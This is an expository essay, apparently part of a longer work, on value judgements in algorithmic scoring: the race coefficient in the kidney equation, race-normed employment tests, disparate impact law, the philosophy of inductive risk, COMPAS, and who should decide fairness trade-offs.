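### A kidney result of 18 becomes 20.9

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 estimated the rate from a patient's creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

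In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their result is 20 or less, even if they are not on dialysis. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the equation gives 18 for both before adjusting for race. The patient who is not Black qualifies, but the Black patient's result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high. The Black patient would qualify only when the unadjusted result reached 20 ÷ 1.159 ≈ 17.3. If kidney function fell by 2 points a year, reaching 17.3 would take about 16 months longer than reaching 20.

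Evidence supported the coefficient. PACE-CME's *New eGFR equations without race* (2021) explains that, in earlier studies, Black participants had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same directly measured kidney function. Without an adjustment, the equation would have underestimated their kidney function. Researchers often attributed the difference to muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine, but race is a poor guide to how much muscle a particular patient has.

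### Removing race from the equation

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, argued that race is a social category, not a biological one. They built a new creatinine equation from 10 studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. They fitted it by the same statistical method as before but without race, according to NephJC's *Time for some new Equations*. They then compared the equations with direct measurements from 4,050 other people, 14.3% of them Black. The table gives the median error.

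| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation reversed the direction of the typical error for Black participants but did not reduce its size much. The error grew for everyone else, and the difference between the groups' errors rose from 3.2 points to 7.5. A single curve fit to two groups with different average creatinine runs between them, so its estimates are too low for one group and too high for the other. With every equation, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, so the new equation was still accurate enough for many clinical uses.

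These figures also suggest that the old coefficient was too large. It turned an underestimate of 7.1 into an overestimate of 3.7, so a coefficient of around 1.10 would probably have fitted these Black participants better than either 1.159 or none. Dropping race was therefore partly a judgement about what a medical formula should contain and which errors do more harm. Overestimating kidney function can delay specialist care and a transplant, while underestimating it can lead a doctor to diagnose kidney disease in a healthy person, reduce the dose of a useful drug or turn down a willing kidney donor. Inker and colleagues calculated that the new creatinine equation would raise the estimated share of Black people with kidney disease, while the share among others would stay about the same or fall.

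Measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that is another marker of kidney function, avoids much of this trade-off but requires an extra blood test. NephJC says that using cystatin C makes a race coefficient unnecessary. The equation that combined creatinine and cystatin C without race was more accurate than the new equation based on creatinine alone, and its errors differed less between Black and other participants.

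### Giving back the waiting time

A new equation alone could not help patients whose waiting time had started late. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, barred kidney-function calculations that include race in June 2022. In December 2022 its board approved a correction for patients already on the list, described in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had a year to review its list.

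UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network, set out the procedure in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Programmes had to find Black patients whose start date depended on the old equation, check whether a calculation without race would have qualified them sooner and, if so, apply to backdate their waiting time. In UNOS's early results, the median correction was 1.7 years. In the first six months, 506 patients with corrected times received a kidney.

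More than 21,000 people had their waiting times corrected, by just over a year and a half on average, according to the American Kidney Fund. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, with a sample of 181,314, linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients. The American Kidney Fund puts the increase at about five transplants for every 1,000 listings. The researchers could not assign the policy at random, so other changes in transplant practice may have contributed.

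The correction applied only to Black patients, but a programme had to show from each patient's own records that the patient had lost time because of the old equation. Within-group scoring, by contrast, raised every Black applicant's score without any such evidence. In both cases someone else could lose out, because a job or a donated kidney can go to only one person.

### Why the two cases point in opposite directions

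Both adjustments explicitly used race and raised Black people's results. A high test score helps a job seeker get a referral, but a high estimate of kidney function keeps a patient from accruing waiting time for a transplant.

| | Employment test | Kidney equation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the adjustment | Give good workers in each group the same chance of referral | Make a result mean the same kidney function in each group |
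| Effect on Black people's access | Raised referrals from 4% to 20% in the committee's calculation | Delayed waiting time for a transplant |
| Effect of removing race | Lowers referrals to 4% in the same calculation | Brings waiting time forward |

The two adjustments also had different purposes. The kidney coefficient was meant to improve calibration, like the separate treatment of men's and women's COMPAS scores that Corbett-Davies and Goel discussed. Within-group scoring gave up calibration, since a Black and a white applicant with the same percentile had different expected performance. Someone who thinks a score should mean the same thing for everyone has a reason to reject the employment adjustment but accept a kidney coefficient of the right size. Someone who cares most about access for a disadvantaged group would keep the employment adjustment and drop the kidney coefficient, while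 a rule against ever using race would exclude both.

Better measurement would ease the conflict in both cases. Under the committee's formula, adjustments shrink as the test predicts performance better. Kidney researchers had a second marker available, cystatin C, which reduced the difference that the race coefficient was meant to correct. But a better employment test would not necessarily close the gap in referrals, because even a perfect predictor would reproduce any real difference in average performance.

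### What US law now allows

The 1991 ban on adjusting employment test scores by race is still in force, as is the ban on using race in credit scores. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions. OPTN policy excludes race from the kidney function calculations used for transplants.

Employers face a second rule, against disparate impact, which means harming one group more than another without a good enough reason, even unintentionally. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black workers at a power plant challenged the company's requirements for a high school diploma and test scores. According to Justia's text of the case, the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose and allowed the requirements. The Supreme Court disagreed because the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the jobs. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which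 banned score adjustments, also wrote this rule into the statute. An employer whose test rejects far more Black applicants could therefore face a lawsuit, but is not allowed to fix the problem by adjusting their scores.

The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The Transportation Department rescinded similar provisions in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did so in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade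 Commission has also given up disparate impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The most important change for hiring came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, explains that the office objected to holding employers liable for unequal effects alone, which it said pushes them to make decisions based on race. The office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related and require only that a practice be rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer equally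 well. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind the courts or repeal the 1991 Act, so workers can still bring their own disparate impact cases. If courts adopt its reasoning, the tests of equally accurate models described earlier will matter more. A rejected applicant might meet the requirement for an equally effective alternative by showing that another model predicts performance just as well with a smaller racial gap, but probably not if that model is slightly less accurate.

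## Which of these choices were value judgements, and who should make them

The table compares the main choice in each case with an alternative that was available.

| Choice made | Alternative | Who gained and who lost | Who decided | Documented? | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm: predict health costs | Predict chronic conditions | White patients gained places; sicker Black patients lost them | The vendor | Not publicly | Yes, by retraining on a new label |
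| Web text: remove every page with a listed word | Judge each page as a whole | Developers got less abusive text; pages about sexual orientation, and probably pages in African American English, disappeared more often | C4's creators | Yes | Yes for the data, but not for models already trained on it |
| Data cleaning: replace outliers automatically | Correct only impossible values | Gaps between groups grew more often than they shrank | Researchers, in these tests | Yes | Only if someone keeps the original values |
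| COMPAS data: drop small racial groups | Keep all six groups | Researchers got simpler comparisons; Asian and Native American defendants vanished from most fairness tests | Each research team | In most papers | Yes, because the full file is public |
| Amsterdam: reweight records by nationality | Train on unweighted records | In tests, non-Western applicants gained and parents lost | The city | Yes | Yes; the city ended the project |
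| Allegheny County: use the highest child's score | Show every child's score | Children whom the report did not name may have gained; larger families and Black families got more high-risk labels | The county and its developers | Yes | Yes, for future reports |
| Lending test: set a threshold for each group | Use one threshold | Minority applicants who would repay gained; the lender lost profit | Researchers | Yes | Yes, immediately |
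| Employment test: rank applicants within racial groups | Rank everyone together | Black and Hispanic applicants gained referrals; others lost them | US Employment Service | Not to applicants | Yes; Congress banned it in 1991 |
| Kidney equation: multiply Black patients' results by 1.159 | Fit the equation without race | Black patients lost waiting time; others moved ahead of them | The equation's authors and the laboratories that used it | Yes | Partly; hospitals have restored waiting time since 2023 |

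The people who bore the errors did not make the choice in any of the real decisions. Amsterdam's benefit recipients came closest, but they could only advise. Publishing a choice did not prevent harm, since the kidney coefficient was public for more than a decade before researchers replaced it. An organisation can often reverse a choice but not its effects. For example, Allegheny County could change its household rule, but it could not undo the investigations that the rule has already caused.

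### The argument from inductive risk

Many scientists and philosophers think that moral and political values may guide what researchers study but should not affect what they conclude. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. If developers could meet it, they could build a scoring model without making moral choices and leave those choices to the people who use the score.

The best-known objection concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

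1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe. The formula for a lender's threshold, *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*), can be used to calculate how sure the scientist needs to be. If wrongly approving the drug does 999 times as much harm as rightly approving it does good, the scientist needs to be 99.9% sure. If the ratio for the buckles is 4 to 1, 80% is enough.

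Even a perfect scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, so the argument does not depend on scientists being biased or choosing their topics for moral reasons. Rudner thought defenders of the ideal had plausible answers to the points about bias and topic choice, because a scientist can try to set personal bias aside and chooses a topic before the research begins. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of method and the way researchers describe their data.

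### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a doctor wants to give children a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, and a vet wants to give the same batch to monkeys. The same evidence could be strong enough for the monkeys but too weak for the children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. If the scientist reports the probability that the vaccine is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh their own risks.

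Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that 98% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal. He also noted that choosing the function that turns evidence into a probability may be a practical decision.

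Philosophers still disagree about the argument. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) concedes that a recent critic has defeated some versions of it, but maintains that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele) accepts that Rudner's reasoning had gaps and tries to fill them for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. That distinction is relevant to scoring models because a developer may hold a private belief without choosing it, but someone has to choose which number the software displays.

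### Which choices can an analyst leave to others?

Jeffrey's reply works well for thresholds. Amsterdam's developers could have supplied the scores and let officials decide how many people to investigate, because moving the threshold doesn't change anyone's score. The reply also works for Allegheny's household rule, since the county could show all the children's scores and let the screener weigh them.

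An official cannot undo the developer's choice of label by moving the threshold. Suppose Patient A will probably cost $12,000 next year and have two active chronic conditions, while Patient B will probably cost $9,000 and have four. An official who sees only the predicted costs cannot select Patient B, who is sicker, without also selecting Patient A, because any threshold low enough to admit B also admits A. A defender of the value-free ideal could reply that choosing a label means choosing a question, which values may guide under the ideal. That reply is consistent with the ideal, but it does not make the developer's choice neutral, because the official still receives the answer to a question that somebody else chose.

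Imputation is a harder case for Jeffrey because the question stays the same. In the example of the ten missing incomes, the bank's choice of average decided whether all ten applicants got a loan. A loan officer who saw only a score could not tell that it was based on a guess. A careful analyst could report a range of probabilities, but the range would still depend on an assumption about why the applicants left their income blank. That assumption is about a matter of fact, but until someone checks it, the bank has to choose between the risk of lending to people who can't repay and the risk of refusing people who can.

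Dropping a group from the training data changes what the model learns, and dropping it from the test data means nobody can measure the model's error rate for that group. Reweighting also changes the model's scores. Changing the threshold later cannot restore what these steps removed.

An analyst could try to save Jeffrey's approach by reporting a separate probability for each combination of label, imputation rule and set of groups, as in a multiverse analysis. An official could reasonably compare four versions, but if there are 61,440, somebody has to choose which ones the official sees, and that choice can depend on value judgements as much as the original one did.

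### Values in recidivism models

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson tests Jeffrey's reply on COMPAS. The maker's guide for practitioners describes five steps: assess the person, interpret the results, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate it. The score belongs to the first step, so the maker could argue that any moral risk comes later, when a judge acts on the score. One judge might use a high score to refuse bail, and another might offer help that prevents reoffending.

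Johnson replies that most machine-learning programs classify people instead of only reporting probabilities, and cites research showing that risk scores influence judges' rulings. Douglas had argued that experts must consider how others will use their statements, because people treat them as authoritative. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells risk scores to courts.

Leaving the decision to judges can also produce new differences between groups. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, according to Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). This happened mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this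 disparity.

Johnson also interprets the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement about inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates emphasise the harm of wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous. Defenders of the tool emphasise the harm of relying on judges who, without it, may be more biased. Both sides are making claims about which errors do more harm, although they often present the dispute as statistical.

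A second argument in Johnson's paper, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that even technical virtues such as simplicity can carry social values. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About 20 years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have. Johnson attributes this to a preference for simple theories that treated men as the standard case. The example only partly supports the argument, because the dose was also a factual mistake that a comparison by sex would have revealed. But it does show that a simplifying assumption can put most of the risk on one group.

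Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at design. Developers have to make trade-offs that reflect values, so their systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions. Biddle applies this to *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of a proprietary risk algorithm in sentencing.

### Values in fairness software

Suppose a developer has three models. Model X is 80% accurate with a gap of 10 points between groups, Model Y is 78% accurate with a gap of 4, and Model Z is 77% accurate with a gap of 6. Everyone should prefer Y to Z, because Y is more accurate and has a smaller gap. X and Y are "Pareto optimal", meaning no available model improves on one measure without doing worse on the other. We cannot tell from the data which of the two is better.

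Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, examines two ways to search for models that balance accuracy and equality. In the first, developers set priorities at the start, such as how much accuracy to give up for each point of equality. In the second, they map the best available trade-offs before choosing one. Champion argues that both methods reliably find Pareto-optimal models, so the evidence leaves developers free to use either. In one comparison on the Adult census data, the second method found better trade-offs in some parts of the range when the aim was equality by sex, and the first did so when the aim was equality by race.

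The reasons Champion gives for choosing between the methods include computing time, precise control over the trade-off and ease of updating. These are values in a broad sense, but preferring faster software is not a judgement about whose errors matter more. The choice may also be less open than Champion suggests, because in the same study the method with built-in priorities could not produce results good enough for comparison on a mathematically harder class of problems.

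The mapping method offers a practical version of Jeffrey's division of labour. Developers can show officials how much each further reduction in a gap would worsen other measures and let them choose. Champion adds that officials who cannot state their priorities may find it helpful to look for a "knee" in the curve, a point beyond which a small gain on one measure causes a large loss on another. But the map includes only the measures that developers chose.

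### How to tell a value judgement from a mistake or noise

Not every disputed choice is a value judgement. A choice is a value judgement if the best option still depends on how much weight someone gives to each outcome once the facts are settled. It is a mistake if people who disagree about which errors matter would still agree to change it once they knew the facts. A difference in results is noise if it appears, disappears or reverses when someone repeats the procedure with a new random split or sample and changes nothing else.

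The test for value judgements resembles a proposal in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020) that researchers should treat moral assumptions like mathematical ones, stating them and then varying them to see whether the conclusion still holds. Cooper applies this to a paper that proposed making a model fairer by collecting more information about the disadvantaged group. That solution appears to harm nobody unless surveillance counts as a harm. Cooper thinks the extra data collection would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending but might be tolerable in health care.

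Most of the cases contain some of each.

| Case | Value judgement | Mistake | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | How to weigh savings against illness | Presenting predicted cost as medical need | The slight improvement from doctors' choices, which chance could explain |
| Text labelling and filtering | Whose view counts when annotators disagree | Treating medical advice as abuse because it contains a listed word | An annotator's wrong click |
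| Data cleaning | Which gap between groups to reduce | Replacing unusual but correct values | Small differences between methods |
| Recoding | Whether to accept less stable results to keep small groups | Including 998 extra reoffenders in the COMPAS file | Fairness scores that depend on a few people |
| Amsterdam | Equalising the false positive share | Probably, using a threshold that suited unrepresentative records | Possibly, part of the reversal in the pilot |
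| Allegheny County | Whether to use relatives' probation records | Calling the chance of removal the chance of harm, unless the label has changed | Differences in AUC between the three models |
| Group thresholds | Which error rates to equalise, if any | Software that helps the group already better off | Different results from identical runs |
| Employment test and kidney equation | Whether a score may use race | Calculating the employment test's racial gap from pooled jobs | Error rates from only 45 Black carpenters |

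The test for mistakes depends on an organisation's stated aim, as the hospital algorithm showed, so an organisation that keeps its aim vague makes its mistakes harder to identify. It can also discourage outsiders from questioning a value judgement by describing that judgement as a technical detail.

Some choices combine fact and value. The size of the kidney coefficient was a factual matter, but whether to use one was a value judgement. Other questions, such as why the errors of Amsterdam's model reversed, are open only because nobody has checked the evidence.

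Dealing with mistakes and noise requires evidence more than authority. Anyone who can show that 998 people do not belong in a file should be able to get them removed, but a value judgement has to be made by someone with the right to make it.

### Who should make the value judgements?

One answer is to leave the choices with developers but require them to document their reasons. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements, because otherwise they make those judgements by intuition or accident. Fazelpour and Danks similarly want developers to state which values their models promote. They point out that politicians with different values can sometimes agree on a policy, whereas even a small difference in values usually leads to a different algorithm, so developers are less able to avoid disagreements about values.

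Published methods and data have helped outsiders find problems, as with C4's blocklist and the extra reoffenders in the COMPAS file. But explaining a choice in writing does not give a developer the right to decide who should face a welfare investigation. Narayanan argues that developers of public systems lack this authority, and that the worst outcome is for them to pick whichever goal is easiest to program.

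In 2016 journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. A fairness measure can show the size of the gap, but it can't determine how much responsibility a company has for correcting the effects of past discrimination. Narayanan would settle such questions through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. Narayanan thinks the public will resist any answer it hasn't been persuaded to accept.

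However, officials may struggle to give developers clear instructions. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by comparing specific policies, rather than by ranking their values before looking for a policy. An official may be unable to say how many needless investigations one detected problem justifies, but may find it easy to choose between two lists of likely results. This is a reason to involve officials while developers are still building and testing a model.

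Public agencies can make these choices without public debate. Applicants did not know that the US Employment Service used separate scoring tables. Narayanan reports that algorithms for allocating donated organs have shifted priorities towards goals such as saving the most lives, with little public awareness. But accountable officials can reverse a choice. Amsterdam's official in charge of social affairs stopped Smart Check after seeing the pilot results, and Congress ended race-based score adjustments. People still disagree about whether these officials chose well.

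The people a model affects may have the strongest claim to be heard. Cooper objects to research that surveys the general public to find the fairest measure, because people disagree about fairness and a majority may be unfair to a minority. Decision-makers could instead give more weight to the community with the most at stake. Amsterdam's Participation Council won changes to the model's inputs but could not stop the experiment. This shows that affected people can change a design, though not that the changes made the model fairer, and a 15-member council cannot represent every group of claimants.

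Johnson proposes ethical review boards modelled on those that approve research on human subjects. Such a board could examine the label, the data and the threshold before an organisation uses a model, and review each new version. Outside review has a mixed record. Smart Check passed three reviews before its pilot failed, and the Allegheny audit covered a version that the county had already replaced.

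Audits can also examine the wrong thing. Narayanan says sellers of hiring software often advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no seller that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to the same video sharply raised a candidate's score. A tool like this could select men and women at equal rates and still fail to predict how well they would do the job.

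Public scrutiny has produced some corrections. Narayanan's examples include Amazon, which scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased by gender, and British police, who changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan believes these changes would not have happened without outside pressure, including legal action or the threat of it where necessary, and found only a few individual successes like these. Nobody in any of the cases compared two ways of dividing authority over the same decision, so the evidence does not show which works best.

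### Does fairness distract from a bigger question?

Sceptics argue that all these arrangements start too late, because they assume that an organisation should use the prediction. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) contends that the central ethical issue with risk assessment is its purpose, not only its bias or accuracy. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had no racial disparity. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants might be unable to understand or challenge their scores.

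Fairness measures can miss other harms because they usually assess one system at a time. Employers use automated interviews and games mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely for the engineers who build the software. A measure that compares applicants for the same job cannot detect this difference. Narayanan describes fairness corrections in hiring as a bandage for a bandage, because the software itself often covers up a hiring process that does not work.

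The argument from inductive risk can support the sceptics. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who met that standard. If they are right, no choice of threshold would make these tools suitable for deciding whom to detain. Their conclusion depends on survey answers about hypothetical crimes, and other methods could produce a different standard.

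Narayanan proposes studying the whole organisation, including its staff, appeals process and budget. A welfare office could compare the benefit of a more accurate model with that of spending the same money on helping more people. A college could predict which students would gain from tutoring instead of which will drop out, since a student who leaves to run a well-funded company probably doesn't need tutoring. These approaches still involve labels, missing data and thresholds, so the choices in the earlier cases would still matter.

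It is also unclear whether fairness research delays deeper reform. Narayanan says that many scholars believe it does, but that the claim is hard to test. Measuring errors by group helped persuade Amsterdam to abandon its model, but the city's caseworkers then went back to making the decision themselves. The strength of the sceptics' objection depends on whether an organisation can avoid the decision. A court can release more defendants before trial without ranking them by risk, but a transplant programme with one kidney and many patients has to choose someone.
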